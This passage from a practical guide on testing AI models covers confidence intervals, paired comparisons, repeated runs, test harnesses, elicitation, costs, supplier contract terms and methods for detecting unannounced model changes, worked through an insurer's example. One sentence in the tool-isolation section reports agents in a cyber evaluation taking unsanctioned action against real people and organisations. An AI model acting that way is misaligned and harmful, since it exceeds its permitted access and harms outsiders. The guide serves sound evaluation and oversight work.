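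$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{200}}\approx3.5\text{ points}$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 6.8 points. A's true pass rate is therefore plausibly anywhere from 53% to 67%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early attempt to bring these methods to AI testing, recommends publishing the standard error and the number of questions with every score.

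This interval applies to accuracy on all similar claims. NIST calls accuracy across that wider population "generalized accuracy" and accuracy on the specific test questions "benchmark accuracy". Two models can clearly differ in benchmark accuracy without clearly differing in generalized accuracy. The insurer cares about generalized accuracy because it already knows how to settle these 200 claims and wants to predict how well the models will handle next year's.

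*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the kind of interval used here for tests with fewer than a few hundred tasks. CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies treating an average of many independent results as normally distributed. The choice of interval hardly matters for A's score of 120 out of 200, where the Wilson interval is 53.1–66.5%, almost the same as the one from the simple formula. It matters a lot for the 40 hard files. If A passes two of them, the simple formula gives an interval from −2% to 12%, which includes impossible negative pass rates, while the Wilson interval is 1–17%.

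#### Comparing two models

Model B passes 132 files, or 66%. The insurer could compare the two scores as if they came from different tests, but both models assessed the same files:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 102 | 18 |
| **A fails** | 30 | 50 |

The 152 files on which both models pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. B wins on $b=30$ files and A on $c=18$, and the standard error of the difference is

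$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}=\sqrt{\frac{0.24-0.0036}{200}}\approx3.4\text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.7 to 12.7 points, which includes zero, so the gain isn't established. Ignoring the pairing would widen the interval to between −3.4 and 15.4 points. As Miller points out, pairing adds precision without requiring more data, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. The paired calculation isn't possible with a leaderboard that publishes only total scores.

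Under its own rule, the insurer keeps A for now, although B is still more likely to be the better model. A different rule might have been sensible if B cost the same as A and switching took an afternoon, but the insurer should have considered that before it saw the scores.

#### How many tasks it would take

The number of tasks needed to detect a lead of $\delta$ is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,v}{\delta^2}$$

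where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real lead at 80%, and $v$ is the variance of the difference on a single task, here 0.2364. For a lead of 6 points, $n$ is about 515. With 200 tasks, the insurer had only about a 41% chance of detecting a lead of that size, so the inconclusive result isn't surprising.

If B's true lead is 3 points and the models disagree just as often, the insurer needs about 2,100 tasks, compared with only 180 for a lead of 10 points. The insurer should therefore first decide how large a lead would justify the trouble of switching. If it decides on 10 points, the existing test is large enough.

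Adding the 300 reserve files to the 200 would almost reach 515, but it would use the whole reserve on one comparison. Adding files because the first result was nearly significant also raises the chance of a false alarm above 5%. The insurer should fix the number of tasks in advance, or judge B on new files alone.

#### Running each task more than once

Models often give different answers to the same question, so part of the uncertainty comes from which answers the insurer happened to get. The International Network notes that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token. One cause it gives is how providers process requests in batches.

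If the insurer runs both models $K$ times on each file and averages the results, the variance becomes

$$v=\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}$$

where $\omega^2$ is the part that comes from the choice of files, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the parts that come from each model's inconsistency. Suppose inconsistency accounts for about half of the 0.2364, or 0.06 for each model. With four runs per file, $v$ drops to about 0.146, and 320 files are enough to detect a 6-point lead. More runs can't bring the number below about 250, because they don't add any new claims.

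The insurer has to average the four results for each file before calculating the standard error. Treating the 800 results as separate tasks would make the overall score look far more certain than it is. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to steady the scores, since this changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the differences between questions.

A pilot with several runs per file can show whether to add more runs or collect more files. NIST demonstrates a method, the generalized linear mixed model, that separates variation between runs from variation between test items. NIST found that models averaged about 83% on both a set of table problems and a set of logic problems, but answered the individual table problems more consistently across runs. For a test like the table problems, more questions would help more than repeated runs. The method can also give narrower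 intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

#### Tasks that belong together

The formulas so far assume that each task is independent. Suppose the insurer had instead asked four questions about each of 50 files to get its 200 tasks. A model that misreads a policy will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so 200 answers contain less information than they seem to. For groups of equal size $m$, Miller's correction for clustered questions reduces to

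$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\mathrm{SE}\times\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. With $m=4$ and $\rho=0.3$, A's margin of error grows from 6.8 to 9.4 points, as if the test had only about 105 tasks. Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test.

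A single storm may produce dozens of very similar claims, so questions can be related even when each file supplies only one. The insurer should record the storm for each file and keep all the files from one storm in the same set. Otherwise, prompts tuned on some of those files could score misleadingly well on the others.

### Noise and outside checks

Small private tests are noisy, and outsiders can't easily check them. Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which the aim is to detect a 3-point lead. By that standard, the insurer's test is far too small.

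A developer that wants to show a 3-point improvement over a rival needs a test of that size, but the insurer only needs to detect a lead large enough to change its decision. A public benchmark with 5,000 questions would give a more precise result, but it would measure something other than performance on household claims. Noise is also less dangerous when the insurer calculates it and accepts an inconclusive result. The main risk is that a manager sees scores of 66% and 60% and signs the contract without considering whether the difference could be noise.

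Scale AI and NIST recently built a private chemistry test with 600 questions. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). Scale has a commercial interest in this claim, but evidence that public benchmarks have leaked supports it. The top models score roughly 67% on the test, and even with 600 questions, that score has a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points.

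The difficulty of outside checks is a harder problem to solve. NIST suggests that evaluators share a representative subset of their tasks and hold back the rest. Those who can't share transcripts can still describe their settings and how they looked for cheating. The insurer could publish its scoring rules and sampling method, along with some retired tasks if it can remove enough personal detail from them. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement could then rerun a random sample of the current tasks.

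Outside bodies may eventually run such tests for their owners. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which organisations submit their own datasets and learn how leading models perform on them. NIST keeps the data out of model training. The first topics are quantum science, genomics and public safety, so the programme probably won't cover household insurance at first. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that NIST is also working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data confidential.

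When the insurer is deciding on a purchase, it mainly has to convince itself, and it can inspect every file. The objection is stronger if the insurer publishes a claim that B is bad at insurance work. B's developer could fairly ask to see the failures, and the insurer would have to decide how many tasks to reveal, and therefore retire, to defend its claim.

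## Running tests in-house and detecting model changes

A good private test can still give a misleading score if a tool breaks, the prompt suits only one of the models, or the provider changes a model partway through. Suppose the insurer has expanded its household claims test to 500 tasks and wants to run models A and B again. After choosing one, it also has to notice if the provider changes that model.

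### A test run in order

#### Fix the model and the harness

The insurer requests each model by its dated version name, because a general name such as "latest" may point to a different model next week. It records the provider, the prompts, the effort setting and the limits on tokens and time, and freezes the version of every software package in the harness. Any later change to these settings starts a new version of the test.

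Alternating between models A and B task by task is safer than running A one week and B the next, because a fault in the insurer's document reader during the second week would look like a weakness of B.

The provider may also be serving the model badly without knowing it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several possible causes, including software bugs and changes to the provider's configuration, and recommends comparing early results with published scores. The insurer could give each model 100 questions from a public benchmark, using the developer's settings. If the insurer gets 70% and the developer reports 90%, the insurer should find out why before paying for the full test.

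#### Isolate the tools

A model that only reads a claim and drafts an assessment needs no tools. If it also looks up repair prices or emails customers, the insurer should connect it to a copy of the price list and a dummy mailbox, with no access to the payment system or the open internet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". An insurance test is much less dangerous, but the model could still do harm by sending a refusal letter to a real customer.

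The US Department of Energy (DOE) advises stopping an agent when it reaches a limit rather than asking the model whether it should continue. It also recommends having a way to stop the agent from outside, such as revoking its login credentials.

#### Repeat the runs

After the pilot, the insurer checks that the logs are complete, then runs all 500 tasks five times. Each log needs a label (debugging, tuning or final). Otherwise, someone may later report a lucky debugging run as the result.

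Repeats also show how consistent a model is. If B passes 66% of its runs, it could pass anywhere from about 13% of claims all five times, if it has the same chance of passing each one, to 66%, if it always gives the same answer to the same claim. The insurer would much prefer the more consistent model, though both have the same average pass rate.

#### Read the transcripts

A score doesn't show why a model failed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many cases in which the model wasn't the cause of a low score. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, led testers to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. On τ-Bench Airline, which tests customer-service agents, errors and ambiguities in the tasks had understated by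 nearly 50% how often frontier agents succeed on all five attempts.

Transcripts can also reveal that a score is too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an agent supplied with TAU-bench had actual benchmark examples in its instructions, which the researchers discovered only after finishing the evaluation. The insurer should therefore read a random sample of passes as well as failures. If it reads only failures, it will correct only the mistakes that lower a model's score, and the score will come out too high.

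A text search helps sort the failures. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats messages such as "command not found" and connection timeouts as signs of a fault in the environment. Calling the wrong tool or repeatedly retrying a failed call suggests that the model is at fault.

| Outcome | Typical sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Real failure | The model had everything it needed and got the claim wrong | Count it as a failure |
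| Refusal | The model declines, or stops without explaining why | Report it separately |
| Technical fault | A timeout, a missing package or a cut-off document | Fix it and rerun the task for both models |
| Scoring fault | The rule rejects a correct draft, or accepts a wrong one | Fix the rule and rescore every draft |
| Limit reached | The run ends before the model has answered | Report it separately, and consider a higher limit |

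Suppose B passes 1,600 of its 2,500 runs, or 64%. Of the 900 failures, 75 are technical faults and 125 are refusals, mostly of claims that describe arson or assault. After the insurer fixes the faults and repeats those 75 runs, 50 of them pass and the score rises to 66%. Leaving out the refusals would raise it to nearly 70%.

The insurer should use the 66%, because a handler has to assess every claim that B refuses. The 70% is more relevant to a public body that wants to know what B could do without its safeguards. That figure assumes B would do as well on the refused claims as on the others, so testing a version without safeguards would be better.

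#### Archive everything

The archive should contain every input, output and tool result, along with the settings and the exact version of the code. If a model or a person scored the drafts, the archive should also include the scoring guide and each decision. With the drafts on file, the insurer can correct a scoring fault it discovers later without paying for the runs again, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. Since the files come from real claims, the archive needs the same protection as the claims.

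### Getting the best out of each model

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. An ambiguous prompt, a missing tool or a low token limit can make a capable model fail. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that adding missing tools often improves performance by over 10%.

Weak elicitation is a particular risk when an organisation compares a new model with the one it already uses. The insurer's staff have probably been improving A's prompt since they bought it. If they give B the same prompt, the test will partly measure how closely B resembles A. AISI describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks", so advice that worked for one model may not help with another.

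The insurer could give its staff the same number of hours to improve each model's prompt, using only the tuning files, and record what they tried. The scoring rules stay the same for both models. The insurer should also use the effort setting it plans to pay for.

#### When more effort stops helping

A token limit affects long tasks most. In a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model AISI tested succeeded until it had at least 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates on software tasks rose by about 25% when the limit went from one million to ten million tokens. On shorter tasks, a low limit may hardly matter. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on even the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite with a limit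 of 2.5 million tokens.

To find the right limit, the insurer can keep doubling it on the tuning files. These are invented results for model B:

| Token limit per run | Score | Runs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 14% | 85% |
| 200,000 | 44% | 40% |
| 400,000 | 65% | 5% |
| 800,000 | 66% | 1% |

Raising the token limit stops helping at about 400,000. The share of runs that hit the limit, shown in the last column, matters more than the score, because with only 55 tuning files a flat score could be chance. If the score had levelled off while 40% of the runs were still hitting the limit, the insurer should have kept raising it.

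The plateau applies only to this harness. A better document reader might raise the score again, with or without more tokens. For the most demanding tasks, evaluators may never reach a plateau. In AISI's simulated attacks, models were still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens.

A token limit can also distort comparisons between models. At 200,000 tokens, a model that writes briefly could outscore a more capable one that needs more tokens.

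### Inspect and related tools

An organisation can use AISI's free framework, *Inspect*, instead of writing its own test software. Each test consists of a dataset of tasks and correct answers, a solver that sends the tasks to the model with whatever prompts and tools the tester chooses, and a scorer that marks the results. Inspect works with models from the main developers and with models on the tester's own machines. It keeps a log of each evaluation, which staff can open in a viewer, and it supports isolated environments, spending limits and rules for approving tool calls.

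According to its package record, AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) came out on 26 September 2026 and is still a beta. A companion library, AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), came out on 23 November and is a convenient source of public benchmarks for checking that a provider is serving a model properly. AISI also has an open-source tool for analysing transcripts, Inspect Scout.

In June 2026, AISI released an Engineering Playbook that covers the infrastructure around Inspect in five layers, from running a test to hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. The first two layers, on evaluating models and isolating them, are enough for most organisations. According to AISI, Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months.

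Inspect does require somebody who can write a little Python. The International Network also suggests Moonshot, a similar tool with public benchmarks already installed.

### What a test costs

Suppose each run uses 180,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, at prices of $4 and $20 per million. The cost in dollars for one model is

$$500\times5\times(0.18\times4+0.02\times20)=2{,}500\times1.12=2{,}800$$

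Testing both models costs $5,600. Staff time can easily cost more than the tokens. Here is the bill for one model, with invented staff times and a wage of $60 an hour:

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 450 million | $1,800 |
| Output tokens | 50 million | $1,000 |
| Reading transcripts | 150, at 15 minutes each | $2,250 |
| Scoring letters by hand | 500, at 5 minutes each | $2,500 |
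| **Total** | | **$7,550** |

The first test will also need perhaps two weeks of setup, or another $4,800.

Running each task once would reduce the token bill from $2,800 to $560, but the insurer would learn nothing about consistency. A higher effort setting would raise the bill from $2,800 to $4,800 if the model wrote three times as many output tokens.

Long agent tasks cost much more. At the same prices and mix of tokens, one run of 30 million tokens costs $168, and 2,500 runs would cost $420,000.

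### Three levels of capacity

| | One part-time analyst | A small team | A shared or contracted laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a test | 80 tasks, two runs each | 500 tasks, five runs each | 50 long agent tasks, five runs each at 30 million tokens |
| Token cost per model | About $180 | $2,800 | $42,000 |
| What it can establish | Whether a model can do a narrow job; leads of about 13 points | Leads of about 5 points; the effect of prompts, tools and effort | Performance on long or dangerous tasks |
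| What it can't establish | Small differences; the safety of agents with powerful tools | What a model would do without its safeguards | Whether a model suits a client's own work, unless the client supplies tasks |

The detectable leads assume that the models' results vary as much as in the insurer's earlier comparison.

The law partner would need only one analyst, working a few days a quarter. The analyst can read every failed transcript from an 80-task test, while a larger team running 2,500 tests can rarely read all of its failures.

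The insurer needs a small team to test prompts, score letters and calculate the uncertainty. An engineer, a senior claims assessor and someone trained in statistics could share the work part-time. They can't test a version without safeguards unless the developer provides it, so their results are weak evidence of how much help a criminal could get from the model.

A public body that wants to assess hacking or biological risks will usually need a specialist laboratory, but Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Another evaluator said that developers often give outsiders just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, so a laboratory may be busiest when a client wants results.

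NIST's programme for testing models on unpublished datasets could make the third level cheaper, but it will start with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An organisation can also combine levels by writing its own tasks and paying a laboratory to run them.

### What to ask a supplier for

| Contract term | What to ask for |
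|---|---|
| Testing and publication | Permission to test the model and to publish scores, methods and examples of failures without the supplier's approval |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for planned changes to the model, the supplier's hidden instructions, filters or numerical precision; two working days after an emergency change |
| Stable versions | A dated version that stays available for a year and overlaps with its successor for three months |
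| Identification | The exact model version in every response |
| Test data | No training on test files, and a fixed date for deleting them |
| Equal treatment | The same model and settings for test requests as for ordinary ones |

The periods are suggestions. The overlap between versions is easy to forget, but the insurer needs it to run the old and new models side by side.

The notice term should cover more than the model, because a supplier can change the answers without changing the weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked some providers about suspected changes to models they served (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't answer.

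A law office probably can't negotiate any of this with a large developer, but the partner can check which of the terms each supplier's standard agreement includes and record the answers in her log. Public bodies have more influence, especially if several use the same wording. The Center for Internet Security's *AI Playbooks for SLTT Cybersecurity Leaders*, written for American state and local governments, include one on evaluating and contracting with AI suppliers.

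Customers need some monitoring of their own, because even a supplier that keeps its promises can't give notice of a change it doesn't know about. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues recount in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) that infrastructure bugs in 2025 degraded the answers to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak, and that Anthropic didn't detect the bugs for weeks.

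### Detecting unannounced changes

#### Sentinel tasks

The simplest monitor is a set of sentinel tasks, which the organisation runs unchanged on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023), an early version, recorded ChatGPT's answers to fixed questions from 21 benchmarks daily and monthly. The insurer can use tasks it has retired from its main test, so that weekly repetition doesn't expose the current ones. Running 40 tasks a week at $1.12 a run costs about $2,300 a year.

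Some of the 40 should be easy claims that the model always passes, because a failure on one of these probably means something has broken. The rest should be claims it usually passes, because those results are more likely to shift after a smaller change.

Sentinel tasks detect only large changes in accuracy. If the model normally passes 32 of the 40, chance alone gives a standard deviation of at most about 2.5 tasks. An alarm set three standard deviations below the average goes off at 24 passes or fewer. The true pass rate would have to drop from 80% to about 60% for a single week's test to have an even chance of triggering the alarm. Combining four weeks of results makes the test more sensitive but delays the alarm.

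#### Comparing distributions of answers

A model's answers can change long before its accuracy does. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the whole distribution of answers, without checking whether they are right. In their main experiments, they gave a model 25 prompts, each asking it to continue a piece of Wikipedia text, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each of two sources. They then measured how similar the answers were within each source and between the two:

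$$D=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

Here $y$ and $y'$ are answers to the same prompt from the old source, and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the new one. The function $k$ is the share of positions at which two answers contain the same token. If the average share is 30% between old answers, between new answers, and between old and new answers, $D$ is zero. If old and new answers match at only 24% of positions and the other two rates stay at 30%, $D$ is 0.12.

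Chance also produces small differences, so the tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates $D$, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a $D$ at least as large as the original, the tester flags a change.

With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical change 77.4% of the time. The changes included storing the weights less precisely and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test detected mild losses of precision much less often. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1.

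A closed model has no published weights to compare with, so the insurer has to collect reference answers from the API when it starts using the model. Later tests can show that the model has changed since then, but not that the provider was serving the right model at the start.

That gap is most serious with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models and found that one service's "GPT-5" gave detectably different answers from the official version. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

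#### Cheaper alarms

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use log probabilities, which show how likely the model considers each possible next token. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and check whether the average log probabilities have shifted. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. (An endpoint is one provider's service for one model.)

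The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. So a buyer who chooses an open-weight model for stability gets it only by running the model on its own machines. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation, though the average rate would predict about six. None of the providers they contacted confirmed a change, so all 37 remain unconfirmed.

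*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. The method uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the response, so that even at temperature zero the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model can make it return only one of them.

Three samples from such a prompt will all show the same token a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. The researchers therefore combined five prompts and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one.

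The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. The study also excluded expensive endpoints, so it is weaker evidence about frontier models.

All these tests react to any change, including a harmless move to new hardware, so the insurer should respond to an alarm by running its sentinel tasks at once, and then the full test if those scores fall.

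#### Correcting for repeated looks

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one out of 20 checks, on average, when the model has not changed. Weekly checks would therefore produce about 2.6 false alarms a year, with a 93% chance of at least one. Monitoring five endpoints weekly would produce about 13 a year.

One solution is to divide the 5% by the number of checks. Each weekly test then uses a threshold of about 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year at or below 5%. At that threshold, 1,000 random splits are not enough, and 10,000 would be better. More real changes will also go undetected, because the threshold is stricter.

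A second solution is to keep the 5% level but repeat the test with fresh answers after every alarm, and to act only if the second test also detects a change. If the two tests were independent, both would give a false alarm in only 0.25% of weeks, or about once in eight years. But they share the same reference answers, so an unrepresentative reference sample could cause repeated false alarms. A large reference sample is worth paying for at the start, since the insurer can't collect more reference answers after the model has changed.

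For most organisations, the second solution is better. It costs little, and the weekly test will usually have another chance to detect a real change that lasts.

### Changed behaviour or lost capability

In 2023, many users complained that ChatGPT was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the task.

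Critics objected that a change in behaviour isn't the same as a loss of capability. The prime-number result is an example. If half the numbers in a test are prime, a model that always answers "composite" scores 50%, however much mathematics it could do with another prompt. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the drop to GPT-4 becoming less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. The study is strong evidence that the service changed, but much weaker evidence that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

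If the insurer's sentinel score falls from 80% to 60%, the insurer should first check whether the score fell only because the model now writes amounts in a format that the scoring program rejects. Next it should try a few reworded prompts and a higher effort setting. If one of these brings the score back to 80%, the model can evidently still do much of the work. If none does, the model is more likely to have lost capability, though another prompt might still have worked.

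Even a return to 80% doesn't prove that the model is as capable as before, because the old version might have scored 90% with the new prompt. The insurer can check this only if it can still run the old version or has already tested it with that prompt. When it first adopts a model, it should therefore run the sentinel tasks with three or four different prompts and keep all the results.

A change in behaviour matters to customers even when the model has lost no capability. If the model gets claims wrong until somebody rewrites the prompt, the insurer has the same number of wrong decisions to correct, whatever the cause. The cause mainly affects the remedy. A new prompt may fix changed behaviour in an afternoon, while a lost capability may mean going back to the earlier version or changing supplier.
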